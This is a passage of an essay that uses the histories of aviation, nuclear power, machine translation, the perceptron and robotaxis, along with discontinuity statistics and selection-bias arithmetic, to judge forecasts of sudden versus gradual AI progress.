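The history of flight mostly supports Christiano. Even the Wrights' complete Flyer had no economic effect, and by the time aeroplanes mattered to travellers, thousands of people were building and improving them. Yudkowsky is right that a machine can contain nearly all of a technology and still be unable to do what the technology is for, since the Wrights' 1902 glider had much of the Flyer's design but could not take off under its own power.

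Fission is a harder case for Christiano, who conceded that the atomic bomb was closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than almost any other technology. But he thought its cost made it less of an exception. He estimated that the project cost tens of billions of dollars, presumably in today's money, and thought it would have taken a few more years and a similar sum again before nuclear weapons clearly beat conventional ones in destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky complained that anyone can make a jump disappear by measuring destruction against a whole industry's spending instead of per bomb. His objection has some merit, but the economic question here is about cost.

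The reactor is a poor example of sudden impact, though. It crossed the threshold Yudkowsky described, but it produced only about half a watt on its first day. Both the reactor and the bomb depend on *k* passing one, yet the first reactor was as useless for supplying power as the Flyer was for transport. An abrupt change in the physics therefore doesn't determine how much a first version matters.

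Much of the disagreement is about which AI system corresponds to the Flyer. Nate Soares, summarizing a later discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, said that for Christiano's side it was AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. On that view, AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened, and the field is now in the long period of improvement that followed. Yudkowsky's side compared the Flyer only to AGI, which nobody had yet built. Even on that view, if AGI develops as aircraft did, the first version will be feeble. To argue that it will be powerful from the start, Yudkowsky has to rely on analogies to the atomic bomb and human evolution.

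### Whether other technologies are evidence about AI

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the history of technology was nearly irrelevant. He argued that how powerful a first version is depends on how that particular technology works, and that steam engines and telescopes work nothing like minds. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that entirely new physics would let humans build bombs that could level a city. Even a little uncertain knowledge of that physics would be far more useful for judging whether the first such bomb would also destroy the Earth than a record of how large people had built their ships. He compared relying on the historical record to worrying, while in a bookshop, that most shops don't sell books. For AI, he thought the most relevant fact was that general intelligence had already let humans take over the world.

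Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that details should outweigh history once somebody knows them, but thought people should start from history until then. If a hypothetical one in 20 past technologies had made a jump of the relevant kind, someone in 1800 should give the alien's catastrophe about a 5 per cent chance, and raise it on hearing that the bomb used new physics. Shah compared this to guessing whether a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. The chance is below 10 per cent until one learns that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

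New physics was a reason to expect something special from nuclear weapons. Nobody would have expected anything special when conventional bombs first became big enough to demolish a football stadium. Shah saw no similar reason in the case of AI and wondered why AGI should not be ordinary AI on a larger scale. Bensinger answered that his argument relied on the example of humans and did not need AGI to involve a mysterious new principle.

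The human example is disputed. Jaan Tallinn, who also took part, summarised one side as believing that evolution happened to produce a core of general reasoning that took hominids from recognising bananas to building spaceships. The other side thinks that human brains merely became good enough for knowledge to accumulate across generations, and that culture produced the later advances. Bensinger can set aside the record of other technologies only if he has a better source of information, and his opponents did not accept that human evolution was one.

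Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a more practical worry. If not knowing the physics justified giving a sudden jump in AI more than a 5 per cent chance, he could not see how to avoid giving the same to every startup with a plausible plan to revolutionise its industry. He mentioned the investor Peter Thiel, who had been very successful overall and had backed many companies with grand plans for physical products. Karnofsky did not think any of those companies had come close to achieving their plans.

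Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested that forecasters can learn about people from old cases even when the technologies have nothing in common. The cases indicate, for example, how rarely anyone makes a great leap of insight. Bensinger replied that this would have been practically no help to someone in 1800 trying to predict the power of a nuclear bomb. He is right, but it could still help forecasters estimate whether a small team is likely to find a shortcut that everyone else has missed.

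### Counting the jumps

Shah's method needs a figure for how often technologies jump. The most systematic attempt to find one is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020. It converts each jump, or discontinuity, into years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

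(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

The researchers called a discontinuity large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it clearly departed from a trend regular enough to extrapolate. They examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, which appeared in 12 of the trends (32 per cent). The researchers warn that this share is at most a loose upper bound for technology in general, because they picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities. Even so, large, robust discontinuities accounted for only 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend.

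Several famous breakthroughs barely changed existing trends. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in US syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump that large between 1984 and 2018. Aeroplane speed records had only one between 1903 and 1976, a jump in 1956 equal to 19 years of progress. This fits Christiano's view that progress is steady where many people are working on it.

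AlexNet did not produce a ten-year discontinuity in image recognition either. But the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results from which to estimate a trend, so their finding is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary step.

The number of years also depends on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. The Great Eastern, a steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. The number doesn't measure importance either. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure, while nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive. The researchers found no clear jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though they had little evidence on this.

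The forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at a broader list of 50 technologies, from aviation and aluminium to condoms and roller coasters, and judged whether each had plausibly had a discontinuity at any point in its history. He judged that 12 (24 per cent) had a big one, counting the transistor, about which he was unsure. The list includes perpetual motion machines, so it does not consist only of successes. But Sempere relied on his own judgement rather than measured trends, and some of his verdicts are debatable. For example, he credited the Wrights with a big jump, whereas AI Impacts found nothing unusual in the speed records until 1956.

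Shah thought 24 per cent was a reasonable probability for a big jump at some point in a field's history. For the jump he was debating with Yudkowsky's side, his reasons together pointed to a probability far below 5 per cent, before he allowed for his whole approach being mistaken. The main disagreement was still whether AGI involves something qualitatively new. Shah also questioned individual entries, such as the MOSFET, the kind of transistor that made modern chips possible, because it was at first slower and less reliable than the existing kind. Another reader pointed out that Sempere's figure covers a technology's entire development, whereas Yudkowsky needs a jump at the point when AI becomes AGI.

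AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1 per cent chance in any one decade, compared with 32 per cent over a trend's whole recorded history. Some of those histories include centuries of slow progress, so 1 per cent is probably too low for a busy modern field. But applying 24 or 32 per cent to the next ten years greatly overestimates the chance.

### Crossing the Atlantic

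A jump in one measure can come from steady progress in others. The 1903 Flyer moved through the air at about 30 miles an hour, though a strong headwind cut its ground speed to about a third of that. Its airspeed was roughly the speed of the fastest liner in the years before the First World War. An aeroplane with enough range could have kept up with the liners from the beginning, but the Flyer came down after 852 feet. Ships kept the Atlantic record for the next 16 years, even as aeroplanes got faster, because no aeroplane could reach the other side.

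In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nearly 1,900 miles nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland. AI Impacts gives their speed as 106 knots, about four times that of the best ship, and counts the increase as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best ship made 26 knots, that rate was only about a fifth of a knot a year.

The record for the fastest ocean crossing could jump without an abrupt change in the speed or range of aeroplanes, because only a vehicle that can cross the ocean can hold it. The record followed the speed of ships until an aeroplane had enough range, and then switched to the speed of aeroplanes. If the Flyer had had the range in 1903, the record would hardly have moved. A wider ocean would have delayed the first crossing and made the jump bigger, because aeroplanes would have had longer to get faster.

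The flight was also a typical first version. It ended in a crash landing, and nearly four more decades passed before more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea. Passengers needed aeroplanes that were safe and affordable as well as able to fly that far.

### How steady progress becomes sudden usefulness

Passing a threshold changes an economic measure suddenly only if many users are waiting for the same one. Suppose 100 towns want an air link to a city, and the range of aeroplanes grows by 100 miles a year. If the towns are evenly spaced from 10 to 1,000 miles away, airlines can connect ten more each year for ten years. If the towns are all on an island 950 miles away, the same improvement lets airlines connect none for nine years and then all of them in the tenth.

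Reliability can create a threshold of this kind. In the conversation where Christiano and colleagues discussed the Flyer, Yudkowsky called a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations economically almost worthless. If a journey includes 100 situations and failures are independent, the car completes only 37 per cent of its journeys (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it handles 99.9 per cent of situations, it completes 90 per cent of journeys, and at 99.99 per cent it completes 99 per cent. Engineers could cut the error rate at a constant pace for years and still gain nearly all their customers within a short period.

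Developers can make a system useful before it reaches such a threshold by finding easier uses for it. Yudkowsky himself said that the 99 per cent car would work in a new city with fenced roads and no human drivers, though he thought the law would stop anyone from building one. Testing can also make usefulness arrive more slowly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that some AI systems have to make mistakes in the real world before developers can correct those mistakes. Collecting the mistakes takes time, and people may not want the systems tested on them.

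Board games are different, because a program can play millions of games against itself. *The Problem*, a later statement of the case for sudden jumps, emphasises that AI systems spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in board games and protein-structure prediction before far surpassing them. This is good evidence about tasks where developers can train and score a system on a computer, but weaker evidence about work where the system has to deal with customers, traffic or regulators.

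### When people can see a threshold coming

To predict when a technology will pass a threshold, a forecaster must know which quality is holding it back, how fast that quality is improving, and what level it has to reach. Yudkowsky accepts that this kind of prediction sometimes works. In the later session, he told Christiano and colleagues that people are generally bad at predicting the next surprise, but he made an exception for a steady graph with a well-understood threshold that is not far off compared with the length of the graph so far.

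The Atlantic nearly met those conditions. Its width was known, and the Wrights' longest flight had grown from 24 miles in October 1905 to about 77 miles on December 31, 1908, doubling about every 1.9 years. A crossing needed between four and five more doublings, which at that rate would have taken until late 1917, about a year and a half before Alcock and Brown flew. But a forecaster who started from the 852-foot flight of December 1903 would have found a doubling every seven months and expected the crossing before the end of 1911. The better forecast was also partly luck, because the brothers had not flown for most of the period between their 1905 and 1908 records, and nobody in 1908 knew that a war would soon bring funding for long-range bombers.

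Fermi's team had a better graph in 1942. They counted neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium to the pile, and used the rising count to work out roughly which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. Nobody could have drawn that graph before the discovery of fission.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what such a graph would show for AI. Christiano suggested tracking how long AI systems take to do a task, how good their results are, and how well they can advance AI research without human help. He expected all of these to improve continuously. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure real progress in AI, and asked what the vertical axis would be.

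## Early signals that were overrated

Langley's aeroplane never flew, but people have also overrated technologies that had already worked in front of witnesses. Forecasts about such technologies can go wrong in three ways. The technology may fail, meaning that people never adopt it or later abandon it. It may arrive late, doing roughly what the forecaster promised but years or decades after the predicted date. It may also arrive in a narrower form, serving fewer people, working in fewer places or costing more than the forecaster expected. Investors can lose everything in all three cases, but a forecast of the technology's eventual effect on the economy is badly wrong only if the technology fails or stays narrow.

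### Supersonic airliners

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would cruise at about twice the speed of sound. By 1967, sixteen airlines held options on 74 of them. That year the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was overseeing a larger American rival, forecast that airlines would buy about 500 of the American aircraft by 1990. Concorde first flew in March 1969 and met its speed target the next year, when it passed twice the speed of sound.

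Most airlines did not buy Concorde. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, and most of the others followed. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the national airlines of the two countries that paid to develop them. Congress had stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, before Boeing finished a prototype. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since.

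Airlines pulled out of Concorde mainly because of cost. It had about 100 seats and burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as the Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970. It also made a sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over land, which left mainly ocean routes. The jump in oil prices made Concorde even more expensive to fly, but it began nine months after Pan Am and TWA had pulled out.

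The 74 options that airlines took on Concorde were a weaker signal of demand than they looked. Each option reserved a place in the queue, and an airline could drop it at little cost. Even an airline that doubted Concorde would be profitable had a reason to take a few options in case its rivals' passengers loved the plane. The options therefore probably reflected fear of being left behind as well as expected demand.

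Supersonic passenger flight came closest of the five cases to outright failure, although the aircraft itself worked for 27 years. Airliners now cruise about as fast as the jets of the late 1950s, and at less than half the speed that the San Mateo Daily Journal's column cited as proof of progress. Engineers have improved airliners mainly in cost, range and safety.

### Electricity "too cheap to meter"

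An experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in December 1951. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". He also predicted much longer human lifespans and an end to great famines.

Defenders of nuclear power have argued since at least 1980 that Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" referred to fusion, not fission, which powers every commercial reactor. The commission was running a secret fusion programme that he championed, so he could not have named it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by its historian Thomas Wellock, largely rejects this defence. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he meant fusion, and the rest of the speech was about fission. A few days later, radio interviewers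 asked him about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He replied that the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

The radio interview seems to settle the question. Strauss did say in the speech that he was predicting as a private person, and that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions. He also compared electricity with water that was too cheap to be metered, which suggests he expected households to pay a small fixed charge, a slightly less extravagant prediction than free power.

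Nuclear power supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, but it has not become the power "too cheap to meter" that Strauss predicted. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a power company, called the phrase "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for a fifth of a $100 bill, free fuel would cut the bill to $80, because the company would still have to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. If the new kind of station costs more to build than the old one, the bill might not fall at all.

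Specialists knew at the time that atomic power would not be cheap. Arjun Makhijani, a critic of the industry, quotes General Electric's director of research saying in 1951 that it was expensive, "not cheap power as the public has been led to believe". He says several government and corporate studies had reached similar conclusions before Strauss spoke. Makhijani suspects deliberate propaganda, whereas Wellock describes Strauss as an optimist speaking for himself. On either account, a forecaster in 1954 would have done better to ask a power company than the chairman of the commission. William Laurence, the New York Times's science reporter, wrote that within a decade only hydroelectric power would be able to compete with nuclear fuel on price, but even cheap fuel would not have made the electricity cheap.

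### The translating machine of 1954

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed fluent English almost at once. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages. IBM planned to build a computer specially for the job and, according to the New York Times report reprinted in Hutchins (1994), expected it to be ready in three to five years.

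Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how the program translated Russian into English. Its dictionary held 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents and a few code numbers. Six rules determined how the computer used the codes. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, with the words the other way round. The entry for *mayor* had the code 110, which made the program look back for a word with the code 21. *Gyeneral* had that code, so the program swapped the two words. Under another rule, the program used the ending after the stem *ugl-* to choose between "angle" and "coal".

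The rules could compare only neighbouring items. The more than 60 sentences included no negatives or questions, and nearly all their verbs were in the third person. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore". Reporters preferred the 20 or so on other subjects, but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for these. Hutchins describes the demonstration as a showcase meant to attract money, though he does not call it a fraud, since the program really ran and produced the translations.

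The 1954 demonstration of machine translation won Georgetown a large grant in 1956, which came from the Central Intelligence Agency through the National Science Foundation. The researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. Neil Macdonald, a journalist who covered the demonstration, had cautioned that 250 words and six rules were "simply a 'Kitty Hawk' flight". He was right that the system was crude. But the Wrights could develop the 1903 Flyer into the machine that flew for 39 minutes in 1905, while the Georgetown team had to start again. The translation program had no roadmap, in the terms Evans used for the Flyer and the Rocket Belt.

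Ten years of disappointing results led the funders to appoint the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In its 1966 report, the committee complained that people had to edit machine translations extensively before anyone could use them. It pointed out that the output of the 1954 demonstration had needed no editing, while that of later Georgetown systems did. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a mistake, because the later programs had to translate texts that nobody had picked to suit them. The demonstration therefore raised hopes too high in 1954 and made real progress look like decline in 1966. Hutchins recounts that the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

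Machine translation arrived late, and in narrower forms first. The US Air Force began using a system called Systran in 1970 to get the gist of Russian technical papers, and from the late 1970s a Canadian program translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences. Google offered free translation to the public in 2006. Dostert's forecast was too early by between eleven years and half a century, depending on what counts as "important functional areas".

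### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had designed it as a simple model of nerve cells, and an IBM computer simulated it. After about 50 trials, the simulation learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious. According to the report, a first machine that could read and write would be ready in about a year, for $100,000, and later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly.

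A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a set level. When the output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights. This design suits the task with the cards well. If every position on the right has a weight of 1 and every position on the left has a weight of −1, the total is positive for a mark on the right and negative for one on the left.

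A slightly different question defeats it. Suppose a card has two squares, and the perceptron must answer "yes" only if exactly one of them contains a mark. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the level *t*. A blank card has a total of zero and must get a "no", so *t* cannot be below zero. A mark in either square alone must get a "yes", so *a* and *b* are both greater than *t*. But then

*a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*

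and a card with both squares marked also gets a "yes", which is wrong. No amount of training can fix this. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a general analysis of such limits in 1969, and interest in neural networks declined for more than a decade.

Networks with several layers of these units can answer the question, but researchers had no widely used way to train them until the 1980s. Researchers also needed far faster computers and far more examples, which they had by the time of AlexNet in 2012. Phones now use neural networks to recognise faces and translate speech, as predicted in 1958, but those predictions took more than fifty years to come true. The 1958 prediction about consciousness remains disputed at best.

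Minsky predicted dates no better than the Navy did. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans quotes his 1970 claim that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky had correctly identified what was wrong with one design, but that did not help him judge how far off such a machine was.

### Self-driving cars

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel. That December Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

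None of this happened on time. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and then grew slowly. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* reports that the figure had passed 500,000 by early 2026. A later UA.News article, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, gives the same weekly figure even though Waymo had reached 15 markets by then, so it is unclear how fast ridership grew during the rest of the year.

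Other companies are further behind or harder to measure. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that in November the Texas state register listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles for driverless operation, though a registered car may not be carrying passengers. In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in total, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that the company did not say whether this included miles with a human supervisor. 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), an article on the quarterly results of China's Baidu, reports that the company's Apollo Go service had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026 and had driven over 390 million kilometres autonomously. These cities include London, where Apollo Go was still testing.

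Robotaxis have arrived late and in a narrower form. Waymo's cars stay within mapped service areas. The Las Vegas service area covered 24 square miles in October 2026, and riders in Los Angeles still could not take a Waymo to the main airport in November, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports. Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day, while Uber handled more than 30 million rides and deliveries a day worldwide in 2025.

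Alphabet's accounts do not yet show Waymo as more than a cost. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, 0.29 per cent of Alphabet's revenue, and lost $2.05 billion. The division also contains other businesses, so these figures overstate Waymo's revenue and may overstate its losses.

### From a demonstration to everyday use

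A demonstration shows what a technology can do under chosen conditions. Customers need it to work in conditions they don't control, nearly every time, and at a price they will pay. Concorde and nuclear power met the first two requirements reasonably well but not the third. The translating machine and the perceptron failed as soon as people gave them different sentences or questions. In 2015, self-driving cars could handle a chosen route but not the rare events that a large fleet meets every day.

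Small failure rates add up in any long process, as they do for Yudkowsky's car that handles 99 per cent of road situations. If a process has 20 steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole process finishes about 36 per cent of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a process succeeds 36 per cent of the time, a presenter who can make three attempts and show the best one will have a flawless run about 74 per cent of the time (1 − 0.64³). A customer who runs the process 1,000 times a month will see about 640 failures. To raise the completion rate to 90 per cent, engineers must raise the success rate of each step to about 99.5 per cent, which means removing roughly nine in ten of the remaining errors. This may take years, during which the demonstration will look much the same.

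Steps in real processes are rarely independent, and people can often catch mistakes. If someone notices every failed step and the system retries it once, each step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.05²), and the whole process finishes about 95 per cent of the time. This is one reason narrower uses come first. A scientist who reads a rough translation can ask a human translator to redo a doubtful paragraph, and the weather bulletins were so uniform that few sentences went wrong. Checking helps less when it takes as much effort as doing the work, or when the mistake can't be undone, as in a collision.

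The size of the operation matters too. A car that needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles will complete a ten-mile demonstration about 99 times in 100, so someone watching one ride could not tell it from a car a hundred times more reliable. A fleet of 1,000 of the less reliable cars, each driving 100 miles a day, will need about 100 rescues a day.

How much a successful trial proves depends on who picked the test. The Georgetown team built its program around its own test sentences, so the program's success gave almost no information about how well it would translate other sentences. If a stranger had drawn 60 sentences at random from Russian chemistry journals and the program had translated them all correctly, an error rate of 5 per cent or more would have been unlikely, because a program with such a rate would pass that test less than 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

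Proving that a car is safe takes far more evidence. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with similar confidence that its cars cause fewer than one per 100 million. Waymo had driven just over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, more than ten years after Mahan's ride. Injuries are more common than deaths, so Waymo can compare them sooner, and it reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own and covers five areas where it chose to operate, but it is a far better guide to everyday use than any single ride.

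### Wrong about the date, right about the direction

In defence of the early enthusiasts, machines now translate, neural networks recognise faces, and cars drive themselves. Anyone who dismissed these ideas for good in 1966, 1969 or 2020 made a larger mistake than someone who expected them too soon. Evans suspected in 2020 that the roadmap for self-driving cars had run out, but the tenfold growth in Waymo's rides from 2024 to 2026 is strong evidence against that.

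This defence is too generous if any later success counts. People had wanted machines to translate long before 1954, and almost nothing could disprove a forecast that they would do so someday, by some method. A fairer test is whether the demonstrated system led to the one that eventually worked. Self-driving cars pass this test most clearly, since Waymo is the same project that gave Mahan his ride. The perceptron passes in part, because modern networks still multiply inputs by weights and adjust the weights after errors, though they need many layers and a different training method. The Georgetown program fails, because its makers dropped its rules within months of getting the money to develop them. Its audience was right about where translation was heading, but learned little about it from the demonstration.

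Investors could be right that self-driving cars were coming and still lose money. Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding robotaxi work at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo's weekly rides had tripled since May of that year.

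## How selection distorts the comparison

A writer can encourage investors in AI by telling them about the Wrights or warn them by telling them about Concorde, and both stories are true. In either case, the writer has chosen a past technology, an event in its history to start counting from and an event to stop at. Each choice can change the forecast, and the writer may have made all of them after deciding what to believe about AI.

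### Choosing the case

People who argue from unnoticed success often list inventions that were once dismissed, such as the aeroplane, the telephone and the personal computer, and conclude that some claim about AI that is dismissed now may well be right. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered arguments of this kind in his book Broca's Brain, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes*. He wrote that people laughed at Columbus, at the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and at the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown." The sentence before it, which Quotewise includes, shows that he meant people with fringe beliefs who answer criticism by pointing to ridiculed geniuses.

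Columbus, Fulton and the Wrights are on the list because they succeeded. Choosing cases for their success, and then treating their early features as signs of success, is selection on the outcome. A list of successes can show how often people ignored inventors who later succeeded, but an investor needs to know how often ignored inventors succeed, which also depends on how many ignored inventors failed.

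An invented count makes the difference clear. Suppose inventors propose 200 technologies and ten of them succeed.

| | People ignored it early | People noticed it early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Failed | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

A historian who studies only the ten successes will find that people ignored 80 per cent of them, and may think neglect is a promising sign. But people ignored 158 technologies altogether, and eight of those succeeded:

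8 ÷ 158 ≈ 5.1%

An investor who knew nothing about one of the 200 technologies would give it a 5 per cent chance of success, since ten succeeded. Learning that everyone ignores it would raise that chance to 5.1 per cent.

Now suppose outsiders saw repeated, improving demonstrations of nine of the successes and ten of the failures. Nine of the 19 technologies with such demonstrations succeeded, or 47 per cent, compared with one of the 181 without them.

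The two signs differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how common a sign is among successes divided by how common it is among failures. For neglect, the ratio is almost exactly one:

(8 ÷ 10) ÷ (150 ÷ 190) ≈ 1.01

For repeated, improving demonstrations it is much larger:

(9 ÷ 10) ÷ (10 ÷ 190) ≈ 17.1

A forecaster multiplies the odds of success by the ratio. The odds start at ten successes to 190 failures, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 17.1 gives 0.9 to 1, or nine successes to ten failures, which is the same 47 per cent chance of success. A sign with a ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks striking in a biography. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only two of the 200 technologies had succeeded, a sign with a ratio of 17.1 would have raised the chance of success from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

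By October 1905 the wider public was ignoring the Wrights' aeroplane, while farmers near Dayton had watched its flights grow from seconds to more than half an hour. People who apply the story to AI usually stress the neglect, but the longer flights were much better evidence that the machine would matter.

The figure of 17.1 is invented, like the rest of the count, and the real figure may be much lower. Concorde's test flights were also repeated and improved over time.

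### Failures that left no record

A historian who includes failures can still get the wrong answer, because inventors who were ignored and then failed leave few records. Suppose she finds all ten successes and all 40 failures that people noticed, but only ten of the 150 failures that people ignored. Her sample has 60 technologies, of which 17 per cent succeeded. The ignored ones include eight successes and ten failures, a success rate of 44 per cent. Neglect therefore looks like a strong sign of success in her sample, although in the full count about 5 per cent of both ignored and noticed technologies succeeded.

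Storytellers add to the problem by exaggerating how much people ignored the winners. The Wrights would count as ignored in most tellings, but Octave Chanute, Augustus Herring and a British officer all took them seriously within a year. If three of the eight "ignored" successes had attracted this sort of attention, five successes would remain among 155 ignored technologies. The chance of success after neglect would then be 3.2 per cent, and neglect would be slight evidence against an invention's success. To find out whether neglect is really evidence for or against success, someone would have to count failures as carefully as successes.

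The closest thing to a real count uses charts from the research firm Gartner. Every year since 1995, Gartner has placed new technologies on a "hype cycle" that rises to a peak of excessive enthusiasm, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly as people find practical uses. Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, reviewed over two decades of these charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). According to TechRecipe, more than 200 technologies had appeared on them, and only a few, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had grown as expected. Speech recognition appeared on the first chart as nearly finished but took decades longer to mature.

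The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement to disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that disappoint never recover. The share that recovers may be somewhat higher than four in ten, because some technologies that slumped recently have not had time to do so. Recovery can be slow, as it was for neural networks, which spent more than a decade out of favour after Minsky and Papert's criticism.

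But the charts cannot show how often ignored technologies succeed, because they include only technologies that attracted the attention of Gartner's analysts. *Worth Reading* (2020), a summary of Mullany's lessons, includes the lesson that some major technologies went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream. Mullany could find those cases because the technologies later succeeded. Technologies that Gartner overlooked and that then failed are missing from both his list and the charts.

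### Choosing where to start

A forecaster who uses aviation to estimate a date for AI would count from 1903, but people agreed on that starting year only afterwards. Haukur Thorgeirsson, writing on the forum LessWrong, calls the Wrights' Flyer the worst aeroplane ever. He thinks people date the aeroplane to "the year of that useless demo" because the work behind it led to commercial and military aircraft a few years later. If the Wrights' design had been a dead end, historians would presumably start from someone else's machine. Thorgeirsson suggests that people may likewise be able to decide only in hindsight whether AGI is already here.

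Forecasters therefore have to guess which event in AI's history will turn out to be the equivalent of the Flyer. Live Science's *12 game-changing moments in the history of artificial intelligence (AI)* includes three popular candidates: AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012; the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models now use; and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

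The forecaster also has to decide when aviation began to matter. The first scheduled airline opened in 1914, ten years and two weeks after the Wrights' first flight. The DC-3, the first airliner that could cover its costs from fares, entered service after 33 years. Even if AI moves at exactly the pace of aviation, these choices produce six forecasts.

| AI's equivalent of 1903 | Equivalent of the first scheduled airline (11 years later) | Equivalent of the DC-3 (33 years later) |
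|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2023 | 2045 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 2028 | 2050 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2033 | 2055 |

The forecasts range from 2023 to 2055. The choice of starting event accounts for ten years of that range, and the choice of end point accounts for the other 22. An enthusiast can pick 2028 from the grid and a sceptic can pick 2050, and both can have their aviation dates right. If the end point is instead the equivalent of airlines earning 1 per cent of US GDP, which happened about 75 years after Kitty Hawk, the forecasts range from 2087 to 2097.

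The clock should start at a first working demonstration, but the proposed starting events are not all demonstrations of the same kind, and some are easier to defend than others. AlexNet won a contest in sorting photographs. The transformer first appeared in a research paper, as a better way to translate between languages. ChatGPT was a finished service, open to the public from the day it came out. *ChatGPT is our Wright Brothers moment* chose it because it let ordinary people imagine AI as part of their lives. Wilbur's flights at Le Mans in 1908 did the same for aviation, but the 1903 flights at Kitty Hawk hardly did. If 2022 corresponds to 1908, the equivalents of the first airline and the DC-3 come in 2028 and 2050, five years earlier than in the post's own comparison. If a service open to the public corresponds to the airline of 1914, the DC-3's equivalent comes in 2044.

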